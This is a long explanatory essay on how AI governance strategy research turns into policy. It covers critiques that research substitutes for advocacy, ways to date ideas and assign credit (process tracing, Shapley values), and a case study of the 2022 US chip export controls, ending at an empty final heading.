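# How AI strategy research became policy

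## The charge that research takes the place of action

AI strategy researchers study which risks from artificial intelligence matter most and what governments or companies should do about them. They might ask how soon AI systems will match human experts, which countries make the machines used to produce advanced chips, or what a government could require of a company before it releases a new model. The answers usually end up in papers, reports and private memos. Technical researchers, by contrast, try to make the systems themselves safer or easier to understand, while advocates lobby officials or campaign in public for a particular measure.

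University centres, think tanks and small teams inside AI companies do most AI strategy research. Sam Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022) lists, among others, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, and some staff at OpenAI and DeepMind. Clarke guessed that about 60 people then worked on AI governance because they were concerned about AI's very long-term effects.

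Clarke also described how an idea is supposed to become policy. Strategy research, in Clarke's narrow sense, means choosing high-level goals, and "tactics research" means looking for plans that would achieve them. Policy developers turn a plan into a precise request with workable wording. Advocates take the request to the right official at the right moment, and civil servants or company staff carry it out. The broader sense of strategy research, used in the opening sentence above, covers the goals, the plans and the desk work of policy development. Proposals also change as advocates learn in meetings what officials can accept. If all goes well, the result is a policy lever, which is a rule, commitment or institution through which a government or company can change how people build or use AI.

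For years the field put research first. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Luke Muehlhauser (2021) explained the reasoning at Open Philanthropy, a major funder. It was hard to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome, so Open Philanthropy funded research to find such goals, as well as research and advocacy on the few that already seemed worth pursuing.

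Critics think that period should be over, and that writing papers has become a substitute for action. Two detailed versions of the charge come from people inside the AI safety movement who believe that advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity and whose own organisations do advocacy.

### Three researchers for every advocate

In the seven-post series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Jason Green-Lowe (2025) argues that the field has far too many people writing and far too few talking to politicians. He directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws.

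His main evidence is a headcount. He sorted the staff of organisations working on AI governance in the United States by job title, using the organisations' public websites and some help from LinkedIn. He classed researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He split managers and support staff according to the work they supported, and counted some people as half-time. This gave 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, about 3.6 to one.

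He left out government employees, most professors and students, everyone in technical safety, and staff of organisations that recruit, raise funds or run conferences. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI capabilities, and the ten at CAIP, who expected to lose their jobs because most of the movement's institutional donors had declined to fund CAIP. He excluded researchers based in Britain, though he thinks much of their work applies to the United States, and names three British groups with 64 research posts between them. He did not publish the list of names, so anyone who doubts the count has to write to him or redo it.

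His own figures allow a rough check on how much these choices matter. The last row includes an adjustment he makes himself, which assumes that every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and does it half as well as a professional.

| People in the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Plus CAIP's ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
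| Plus Epoch AI's 22 staff, all as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Plus 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| With an allowance for researchers' own advocacy | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |

The imbalance is real under any of these choices. Omitting government staff is more of a problem, because the count then misses a researcher who takes a job in a federal agency and writes a rule there, which is one way a paper can become policy.

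Green-Lowe argues that policy research helps by making advocates more effective, so the value of each researcher depends on how many advocates can use the work. A surveyor, similarly, is worth hiring for a building crew of 1,000 but not for a crew of two. He estimates the value of the field's efforts as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy, so even good ideas achieve almost nothing when P is near zero.

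The formula alone doesn't support Green-Lowe's conclusion. Because it multiplies Q by P, powerful advocacy for worthless ideas also achieves nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that Q grew in proportion to the number of researchers and P in proportion to the number of advocates. The best split of the roughly 258 people in the count would then be half and half, which would raise the product by about 48 percent. That is already a strong case for moving people from research to advocacy. But he wants more advocates than researchers, and in a model of this kind that follows only if Q rises less steeply with extra researchers than P does with extra advocates.

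He thinks research does take the place of action, because researchers have already made the basic case for regulation and Congress has mostly not heard it. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. A few months later a district office director asked him for material explaining what a data centre is, which did not require another paper.

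He also ranks work by its distance from changing AI companies' incentives. Passing a law changes them directly, so he calls it level 0. Persuading legislators is level 1, and drafting a bill is level 2. Level 3 is commenting on someone else's proposal or floating a new idea that nobody has drafted yet. Level 4 is general theory, where he places most of the governance research he has seen. Arguing about the right number for a compute threshold (an amount of computing power used in training, above which legal duties apply) is level 3, as was inventing compute monitoring. He advises researchers who can't or won't become advocates to move one level closer and, after finishing a paper, to spend 5 percent of the time it took on getting it to someone with authority.

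Green-Lowe grants that some abstract research was vital to founding the field, but he complains that the field has largely finished that task while a list of usable proposals still needs advocates.

### Political will as the bottleneck

A year later, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made the same charge with European evidence in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He cites the 3.6 ratio and argues that the main constraint on AI safety is no longer a shortage of policy ideas. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does the kind of work he wants more of, and he tells readers to discount his view for that reason.

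He starts from measures that exist but that nobody enforces. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its best overall score, 35 percent, to Anthropic. A company that copied every best practice in the industry would reach 59 percent. This partly supports him. Copying would gain 24 points, but the other 41 depend on things that no company does yet, and the scores don't show whether anyone knows how to do them. His other main example is DNA synthesis screening, in which firms that sell made-to-order DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. The US government's AI Action Plan mentioned screening, but he writes that it still isn't mandatory anywhere. This is a good example of an old idea that hasn't become law, but it is awkward for his argument because, by his own description, people have advocated it for a long time.

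Officials may fail to act on catastrophic risk from AI because they have never had a serious conversation about it. Segerie guesses, from his own meetings, that this is true of most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world. He also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then checked the submissions with a language model and found that 108 of them, or 7 percent, raised loss of control over AI or something close to it. Segerie then counted about nine that spoke of extinction or human disempowerment. His claim that under 1 percent discuss the very worst outcomes therefore still holds, but the search for "takeover" was a poor measure of how many organisations worry about losing control.

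Meanwhile, of the 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society, according to figures Segerie cites from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying.

To show what political will could achieve, Segerie cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Greenblatt had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if the world carries on roughly as it does now, and about 7 percent under a strong and enforced international agreement. After Greenblatt commented that he now expected a smaller reduction, Segerie said he would change the 7 to 19. These are one person's judgements, and the size of the revision suggests they are uncertain.

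Segerie would like there to be one advocate for every researcher, or even three. But he doesn't oppose research. In *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a shorter version of the post, he writes that "nothing in this post argues for stopping it", and he credits research with finding dangers that nobody had thought of. He first drafted the longer version as "Political Will, Not Research" but softened it because some research bears directly on political will. His examples include studies of what persuades officials, work that turns a vague legal duty into specific requirements, and experiments that demonstrate dangerous behaviour in current models. He also says he'd like to fund the research that proves him wrong. He objects to further study of risks that people already understand well enough to act on, which he calls a form of avoidance.

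### Three claims inside one charge

People who say that research takes the place of action may mean that it never leads to action, that it does so too rarely or too late, or that an extra hour or dollar would do more if spent on advocacy. Each claim needs different evidence, so a good answer to one often doesn't address the others.

A single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that AI strategy research never becomes policy, though neither Green-Lowe nor Segerie relies on that claim. It was still reasonable to suspect this in January 2022, when Clarke's overview came out. A commenter doubted that any idea in AI governance had gone the whole way from strategy to implementation, and asked for case studies from other fields. That October the US government restricted the export of advanced chips to China. CSET had by then mapped the supply chain for such chips, work that Clarke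 classes as strategy research. The order of events proves little by itself, since officials may have reached the same idea without help, so the case also needs evidence linking the studies to the people who wrote the rule.

The charge of "too rarely or too late" is harder to answer, because a list of successes can't settle it. A fair test must count the proposals that failed as well as those that were adopted, and record how long each success took. Even a careful count will have gaps, because much work on AI governance strategy remains unpublished, according to *A summary of current work in AI governance* (2023). The missing work may include both advice that changed policy and advice that was ignored. Judging whether research came too late also requires some standard for how fast is fast enough. Segerie points out that governments built the International Atomic Energy Agency in four years,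 which sounds fast, but he also thinks an AI catastrophe is plausibly only a few years away.

Past successes don't settle the claim about the next hour or dollar. A supply-chain study might have been worth more than any number of lobbyists in 2020, and the next study might still be worth very little because the best topics have been taken or because finished proposals are piling up. Past failures don't settle it either. If good proposals failed for lack of advocates, that is a reason to hire advocates, but if they failed because nobody had worked out the details, that is a reason to do more research.

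There is some evidence on both sides. Green-Lowe's meetings suggest that many offices lack basic facts that any competent visitor could supply. Segerie reports that one employee of the campaign group ControlAI, working alone on the Canadian Parliament, assembled a cross-party group of members and triggered hearings on superintelligence, though hearings may not lead to legislation. But when AI drew a burst of public attention in 2023, a prominent demand from the safety movement was a six-month pause in training the largest models. Some people in the field thought this demand was badly worked out and blamed a shortage of concrete proposals. Advocacy can also achieve little per hour. Segerie cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, the best persuasion method he knows of, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He sensibly takes this as a reason to repeat the message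 many times, but repetition adds to the time needed to change each mind.

One reader suggested to Segerie that plans may be mostly useful after a crisis, when officials look for something to adopt, and that the job beforehand is to have good ones ready. Segerie partly agreed, but said that in a crisis officials pick up plans that already have champions and come from sources they already trust. If he is right, research and advocacy compete for funding less than the ratio suggests, and the main question is which is scarcer at a given moment.

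Measuring how rarely and how late ideas become policy requires dates. An idea can have up to four: its first public statement, the first proposal specific enough to carry out, the first adoption by a company or government, and the first binding law. The length of a delay depends on which two dates are compared, because an idea can move quickly from proposal to adoption and still take many years to become law. Defenders of strategy research most often cite chip export controls, compute thresholds, and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack. They also cite responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises specific safeguards if its models reach specific capabilities, and safety institutes, the government bodies that test the most capable models and study their risks. The comparison should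 also include fellowships that move researchers into government and proposals that stalled.

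## How to date an idea and share the credit

The hardest part of measuring an idea's delay is choosing the start date. Suppose a blogger remarks in 2012 that governments should keep a register of the world's most powerful computers. In 2019 a think tank publishes a full plan, with a size limit, a form for owners and an agency to run it. A government opens a voluntary register in 2021, and its parliament makes registration compulsory in 2024.

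| Start date | Years to the voluntary register | Years to the compulsory one |
|---|---|---|
| The blogger's remark (2012) | 9 | 12 |
| The think tank's plan (2019) | 2 | 5 |

This idea took 12 years to become policy if we count from a vague early remark, but two if we count from a later, detailed paper. A critic can truthfully cite the first figure and a defender the second.

Looking harder for an idea's true origin doesn't help. The political scientist John Kingdon thought the search futile. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is still a standard account of how governments take up ideas. As SuperSummary's study guide to the book explains, ideas come from many sources, and each source has an earlier one. People also search hardest for the origins of ideas that succeeded, which makes those ideas look older than ones that failed.

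The best anyone can do is apply one standard to every case. A remark can count as the first public statement of an idea if it names something a government or company should do, not just a concern. A proposal is specific enough to carry out if an official could start drafting from it without first deciding who must act, when the duty applies or what it requires.

Even with a clear standard, a short delay between a paper and a rule can mislead. If a detailed paper comes out a month before a rule, officials had probably settled the rule's text before they could read the paper. Researchers also send officials private memos long before they publish, and in those cases the publication date is later than the date officials first saw the idea.

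The end date depends on what counts as success. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines success as the formal adoption of an idea as public policy. A company's voluntary promise would not meet that definition, although it may change what the company does years before any law does.

### Seventeen years in medicine

Health researchers have worried about such delays for decades, and they often repeat that evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that measured delays in health research. Three of them arrived at 17 years by measuring different things. Balas and Boren added up results from several earlier studies to cover the time from original research to use. Grant and two colleagues traced papers on the care of newborn babies back through four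 generations of citations, and found 13 years for one treatment, 21 for another and 17 for the other three. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for bringing a drug from discovery to market.

The choice of start date matters here too. Wooding and Grant helped write a study of British heart-disease research, which found that the time from publication to clinical guideline was about 13 years. The estimate rose to 17 years when the team included the time between funding and publication and took other studies into account.

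An average also doesn't show how much cases differ or whether speed did any good. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence supported them. Doctors gave heart-attack patients lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Morris and colleagues point out that some delay is necessary to make sure treatments are safe and effective, and concluded that the existing figures were of limited use for shortening delays.

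The delay can also vary. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. A five-year delay in AI policy would look short beside the 17-year medical figure, but the comparison is loose. The medical count usually ends when doctors change what they do or receive a guideline, whereas a law can pass years before any company changes its behaviour.

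### How officials use research

*Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research* (Davies and Nutley, 2015) argues that scholars have paid too much attention to the direct use of research, in which an official with a question looks for studies, weighs them and applies the answer to a decision. Most people picture research influencing policy this way. The paper draws on Carol Weiss, who worked extensively with the US government and wrote several classic papers on the subject. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) describes seven meanings of research use and argues that social scientists who understood them would be less disappointed with their influence.

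Weiss's best-known idea is that research mostly influences policy through "enlightenment". Findings and concepts spread slowly among officials and change what they regard as a problem, often without anyone remembering which study the change came from. In a 1977 article that Conaway recommends to people who work between research and policy, Weiss wrote that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems."

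If Weiss is right about slow enlightenment, a search for papers that officials copied into rules will miss much of the influence of AI strategy research. That helps anyone defending the research, but slow enlightenment is easy to claim and hard to check. A defender who relies on it still needs some evidence, such as examples of officials who began to describe the problem in new terms after meeting the researchers.

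Kingdon paid more attention to timing. He interviewed more than 240 people involved in US federal policy, mainly in health and transport, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. Kingdon described three more or less separate streams: people notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and politics shifts with elections and the public mood. The three occasionally meet in a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often brief opportunity to join them.

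Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) suggest that people who write proposals may need to have a solution ready before officials want one, because attention often jumps to another problem before anyone has had time to work out options from scratch. Many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can use them.

A proposal may go unused for ten years and then become a rule in four months. The delay comes from waiting for a political opportunity, and doesn't show that the researchers were slow. It also doesn't show whether their work was useful, since many proposals wait for an opportunity that never comes.

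Weiss and Kingdon also differ on where to look for influence. Kingdon thought that presidents, prominent members of Congress and the media mostly decide which problems get attention, while academics, civil servants and congressional staff shape the options. If so, research is more likely to affect the content of a rule than the decision to have one. But in Weiss's account, officials get a sense of what the problem is from research. A case study should check for both kinds of influence, because a paper might supply the wording of a rule that was coming anyway, or persuade a minister to act without affecting the wording.

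### Testing whether a memo mattered

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to judge claims of influence in a single case. They state the claim precisely, list the rival explanations, and look for clues that would tell them apart. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts these clues by what follows from finding them or failing to find them.

Suppose a think tank sends a trade ministry a memo in March recommending that sellers report any order of more than 730 advanced chips. The think tank meant to write 370 but swapped two digits. In October the ministry issues a rule with a reporting threshold, and the think tank tells its donors that the memo shaped the threshold.

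A hoop test looks for evidence that must be present if the claim is true. Here, the memo must have reached the drafting team before the team chose its number. If the team chose the number in February, the claim fails. If the memo arrived in time, the claim passes, but that doesn't prove much, because ministries receive many memos that nobody reads.

A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false. If the October rule also has a limit of 730, somebody very probably copied the memo, including its mistake. If the limit is 500, the claim becomes only slightly less likely, since the drafters may have taken the idea and picked their own number.

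Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, and a 2019 addendum to the article recommends Bayesian methods, which treat the strength of a clue as a matter of degree. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the memo shaped the limit. This figure and the others are invented.

| Clue | Chance of the clue if the memo shaped the limit | Chance if it didn't | Belief if the clue turns up | Belief if it doesn't |
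|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the memo arrived in time | 99% | 50% | 46% | 1% |
| Smoking gun: the rule says 730 | 30% | 1% | 93% | 23% |

Each row starts again from 30 percent. For the smoking gun, the chance that the memo shaped the limit and the rule uses 730 is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The chance that the memo had no effect but the rule still uses 730 is 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007. Dividing 0.09 by the sum of the two gives a 93 percent chance that the memo shaped the limit. Passing the smoking-gun test can therefore come close to establishing the claim, though failing it can't rule the claim out. The hoop test is useful mainly for the opposite purpose, because failing it nearly rules out the claim and passing it doesn't establish it.

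A match is stronger evidence when the clue is unusual. A match on 730 would mean far more than one on a round number such as 1,000, and BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* likewise rates uncommon smoking guns as more persuasive. But the think tank and the ministry might both have copied the 730 from an old industry report. Mahoney notes that real doubt of this kind reduces both tests to "straws in the wind", clues that favor one explanation without settling the question. A minister's praise for the memo at the think tank's anniversary dinner is also weak evidence of this kind.

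Rival explanations can also be true together, a point Collier credits to Sherry Zaks in the addendum. Perhaps a domestic chip maker lobbied for the rule and the drafters took the number 730 from the memo. The number would then be smoking-gun evidence that the limit came from the memo, but no evidence that the ministry needed the memo to act.

### One rule, three contributors

A piece of research deserves credit for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without it, or for how much sooner the outcome came because of it. Suppose a rule has three possible contributors: a paper, a sitting official who wants to act, and a focusing event (a striking incident that draws attention to the problem). With all three, the rule is certain to be adopted. With only the official and the event, the probability is 0.5, because the official may not work out the details in time. If either the official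 or the event is missing, there is no rule.

The obvious way to measure credit is to remove one contributor and see how far the chance of a rule falls. Without the paper, the chance falls from 1 to 0.5, so the paper's credit is 0.5. Without the official, or without the event, it falls to 0, so each of those has a credit of 1. The credits for this one rule add up to 2.5.

The arithmetic is correct. Each number is calculated for a different world with one thing missing, so the numbers need not add up to 1. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, shows that they can even add up to zero. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus at roughly the same time, so removing either man changes little and each gets a credit of zero.

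Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a method of dividing a joint result published by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Each contributor's share is the average amount by which their arrival raises the chance of a rule, taken over every order in which the contributors could arrive.

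| Order of arrival | Paper adds | Official adds | Event adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, official, event | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper, event, official | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Official, paper, event | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Official, event, paper | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Event, paper, official | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Event, official, paper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The averages add up to 1, apart from rounding, because Shapley values always add up to the total. The orders are used only to calculate the averages and don't show who contributed first.

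So the paper's credit is 0.5 or 0.17, depending on the question. A funder who wants to know what would have been lost without the paper should use removal. Someone who has to divide a prize among everyone involved, or wants to stop ten organisations from each claiming full credit for the same rule, should use Shapley values.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) showed that dividing credit can badly mislead someone who is deciding what to do. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and a lift will raise them if four people stand on a platform. Four people will do so anyway. A fifth could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If credit is divided equally, joining gives the fifth person credit for 20 lives, twice as many as going elsewhere, but it saves nobody and leaves ten people to die. Removal gives the right answer, because the miners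 would still be saved without the fifth person. The five rescuers are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are also 20 each, and the same objection applies.

Sempere has a good reply for cases where everyone is still choosing. Suppose twenty people could each join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or do something worth 10 alone. Credit by removal gives each person 100 for joining, so they all join and produce 100 in total. Shapley values give each person only 5 for joining, so they would all work alone and produce 200. But once the others have decided, only one person's choice remains open, and for a single agent the Shapley value is the same as credit by removal.

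Shapley values also depend on how finely one divides the contributors, a weakness that matters more for history. If the official needed a superior's approval, and the superior counts as a fourth contributor, the paper's share drops from 0.17 to 0.125 although nothing about the paper has changed. If the event counts as background instead, because nobody can reward or persuade an event, the paper's share rises to 0.25. Removal gives 0.5 in all three cases, so it is the better measure of whether research made a difference, as long as nobody adds up the results for different contributors.

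Removing one paper at a time fails to credit duplicated work. If two think tanks had written the same paper, removing either one would change nothing, just as we would still have calculus without Newton or without Leibniz. Parfit's solution is to consider what people do together. Removing both papers would lower the chance of a rule by 0.5, and that is the relevant figure when the criticism is of strategy research as a whole.

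Most of the uncertainty is in the 0.5, which is a guess at the chance that there would have been a rule without the paper. Process tracing can improve the guess. If the archives hold a half-finished draft that the official wrote before the paper came out, the chance was probably higher than 0.5, and the paper deserves less credit.

### When research only brings a rule forward

Often a rule would have come eventually without the research, so it makes more sense to count how many years sooner the research brought it about. Counting only whether the rule exists would give the research no credit, even if people were protected for years longer because of it.

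Suppose the rule takes effect in 2023 with the paper. Without it, there is a 50% chance that the official would still have managed by 2023 and a 50% chance that the rule would not have taken effect until another window opened in 2027. The paper's credit is half of four years, or two years. If the rule might never have come without the paper, the calculation would need a cut-off. With a cut-off of 2033, suppose the chances without the paper are 50% for a rule in 2023, 25% for a rule in 2027 and 25% for no rule by 2033. The expected gain is then 0.25 × 4 plus 0.25 × 10, or 3.5 years.

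Medicine gives a rough idea of how much a delay can affect the return on research. In the work on heart disease that Morris and colleagues discuss, health improvements alone gave an annual return of 9 percent on research spending, assuming a delay of 17 years between the spending and the improvements. A delay of 10 years would have raised the return to 13 percent, and one of 25 years would have cut it to 6 percent.

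However, some years matter more than others. A year of safety testing gained just before companies can build a dangerous system may matter far more than a year gained when no system could do much harm. A badly designed rule does damage for longer if it arrives early. The number of years gained can also be negative, which is the critics' basic complaint. If officials are ready to issue a rule but wait two years for a study that changes nothing in it, the study has delayed the rule by two years.

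## Chip export controls: from supply-chain studies to the rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. Officials would normally refuse the licence. Several of the people who designed the rule had spent the previous years writing about chips at a think tank, which makes it a promising example for defenders of AI strategy research. But the first Trump administration had already used export controls against Chinese technology companies, so a similar rule might have come without the think-tank researchers.

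### The case for controlling hardware

Governments can't easily control AI software or data, because people can copy both. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2018), Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, argued that hardware is easier to control because chip production is more centralised, easier to monitor and harder to hide. Hwang expected export controls to play "a significant role" in any attempt to govern AI through hardware. The paper is just specific enough to count as a first public statement of the idea.

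The Commerce Department had long reviewed exports of high-performance computers to certain countries, and in 2015 the Obama administration restricted sales of advanced processors to research sites linked to Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer. Hwang connected such controls with machine learning. He also warned that new techniques might reduce the need for computing power, and that worries about access to chips could speed up the search for such techniques.

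Two months later, OpenAI published a measurement that strategy researchers would use. *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing power behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or roughly tenfold a year. It also described computing power as "unusually quantifiable", unlike the other two drivers of progress, data and better algorithms. This matters for regulation because officials can limit only what they can measure. The post was evidence for the later policy, but OpenAI didn't propose any limits in it and instead asked governments to consider more funding for academic AI research.

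### CSET's advice: machines first, chips later

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET at Georgetown University. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, had led the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) lists the centre's aims, which included writing briefings with practical options for officials and preparing its staff for important policy jobs. Two more grants in 2021 added about $47 million.

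The Commerce Department had asked for comments on possible controls on emerging technologies, and on 10 January 2019 Matheny (2019) replied with a letter about AI. He advised against most controls on AI software because they would be hard to define and easy to evade. He favoured controls on chipmaking equipment, because American, Japanese and Dutch firms sold well over 90 percent of it and a single top-end lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, cost $120 million. But he thought AI chips themselves were "not currently desirable points of export control", because China would learn to make them if it couldn't buy them.

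His main example was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. In 2016, he wrote, export controls stopped Intel from shipping processors for it, so China used its own and had the world's fastest computer within a year and a half. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Chinese chip industry gained the money and the experience.

The restriction may have helped the Chinese chip less than Matheny supposed, because the chip was probably well under way by then. Hwang dates the restriction to 2015 and links it to Tianhe-2, and an article Matheny cites was already reporting on TaihuLight's speed in June 2016. Engineers rarely design a processor and build a record-breaking machine around it in little more than a year.

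A year later, CSET published a fuller version of the advice, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020), which again put chipmaking equipment first. Flynn argued that if China could still buy the machines, a ban on foreign chips would give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and the means to supply it. Without the machines, China would stay dependent on foreign chips, and the countries that make them would keep their leverage. Flynn therefore wrote that broader controls on AI chips would probably be counterproductive "at this time", but supported narrow limits on particular buyers and uses. Congress had prompted this work with a 2018 law that, as CSET explained in a note to the paper, told the Commerce Department to consider controls on emerging technologies.

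Two of Flynn's colleagues, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, supplied much of the technical case. In CSET's *AI Chips*, published in April 2020, they estimated that running the same AI application on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more, so a country without the best chips could still do AI but would pay heavily for it. They also pointed out that the United States and a few allied democracies dominated the supply chain, which gave export controls a chance of working. The shorter companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, cites the measurement from OpenAI's post.

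The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress, had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment by January 2020, according to an article republished by the law firm MassPoint PLLC. Its final report in March 2021 recommended export controls on China.

These bodies shared people, which makes their agreement less impressive. Matheny was an NSCAI commissioner while he ran CSET. Khan also worked with researchers at GovAI, then part of Oxford University. He co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review of the US government's tools for shaping AI, with seven others. The paper thanks both Matheny and Flynn for comments.

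### From Georgetown to the White House

By 2021 Matheny, Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had moved from CSET to the Biden administration, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the NSCAI, had also joined. They took posts on the National Security Council and in the White House science office. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials to reconstruct what followed.

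The group had instructions to start work on chipmaking equipment as early as the transition between administrations. With support from national security adviser Jake Sullivan, they turned their ideas into a plan and extended it to AI chips. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect, because he got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate.

The extension to chips went beyond what Matheny and Flynn had advised, and Buchanan's account suggests a reason. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he traced his conviction about computing power to two technical results from 2020. One was a paper on scaling laws, the mathematical relationships between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it. The other was GPT-3, a language model that seemed to confirm those laws. That summer he argued in *Foreign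 Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. Technical researchers therefore deserve some of the credit for the chip limits, since they had given strategists a reason to think that computing power would matter even more than strategists had supposed.

Turning the theory into a rule took nearly two years. Buchanan recalled someone telling him in a meeting that he had worked out the theory, but they were dealing with practice. He thought some of the delay was justified, since the decision would cut China off from a very important technology and affect Nvidia, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

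The dates show that the officials had settled the main elements well before any crisis:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | The team is at work on equipment controls |
| December 2021 | Sullivan asks why the legal tool planned for China shouldn't also apply to Russia |
| Early 2022 | Biden approves the controls |
| 2 August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan, and China responds with military exercises |
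| August 2022 | Officials privately tell Nvidia that it needs licences to sell two chips to China |
| 16 September 2022 | Sullivan calls for "as large of a lead as possible" |
| 7 October 2022 | The Commerce Department issues the rule |

One former official told The Wire China that Beijing's reaction to the Pelosi visit created an "enabling environment". This was at most a minor policy window, because Biden had approved the controls months earlier. A commercial deadline probably mattered more. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip so far, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

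### What the rule restricted

The rule used two measurements to define which chips were too powerful to export. The first was a performance score, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length stops a seller from making a chip look weaker by quoting its speed on longer numbers, which take more work. The second was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Training a large model takes many chips that constantly share results, so a slow connection can leave fast chips idle.

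A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, a score of 4,800 and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The officials had evidently set both limits to cover Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992, and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

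Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800. It did calculations as fast as an A100, and so had the same score, but Nvidia had slowed its interconnect to 400 gigabytes per second. The rule didn't apply because the chip met only one of its two conditions. Nvidia also slowed the H100's interconnect and sold the result as the H800.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed interconnect speed from the test. Any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which blocked the A800 and the H800. To stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of smaller chips, officials also added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more, and further limits covered chips between these thresholds.

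Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit within the new limits. Its score of 2,368 is just under one limit, 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is just under another, 3.2. The table uses Nvidia's specifications, with the larger scores rounded.

| Chip | Score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Licence needed under 2022 limits | Licence needed under 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
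| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The H20's high interconnect speed shows what happened when the government stopped limiting it: Nvidia cut the processing power instead.

The other half of the 2022 rule dealt with Chinese chip factories. It restricted the supply of American equipment and expertise to plants making logic chips, which do calculations, at the "14 or 16 nanometre" generation or better, and set separate limits for plants making advanced memory. American citizens and residents also needed permission to help such plants.

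Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and they can be shipped to China without passing through the United States. The October 2022 rule therefore relied on the foreign direct product rule, an older provision that lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. Officials applied that provision to AI chips, but they negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments over chipmaking machines instead of using it to block them. Both governments agreed in January 2023 to adopt similar controls, and IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* dates Japan's announcement to May and the Netherlands' to June.

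### How much came from the research

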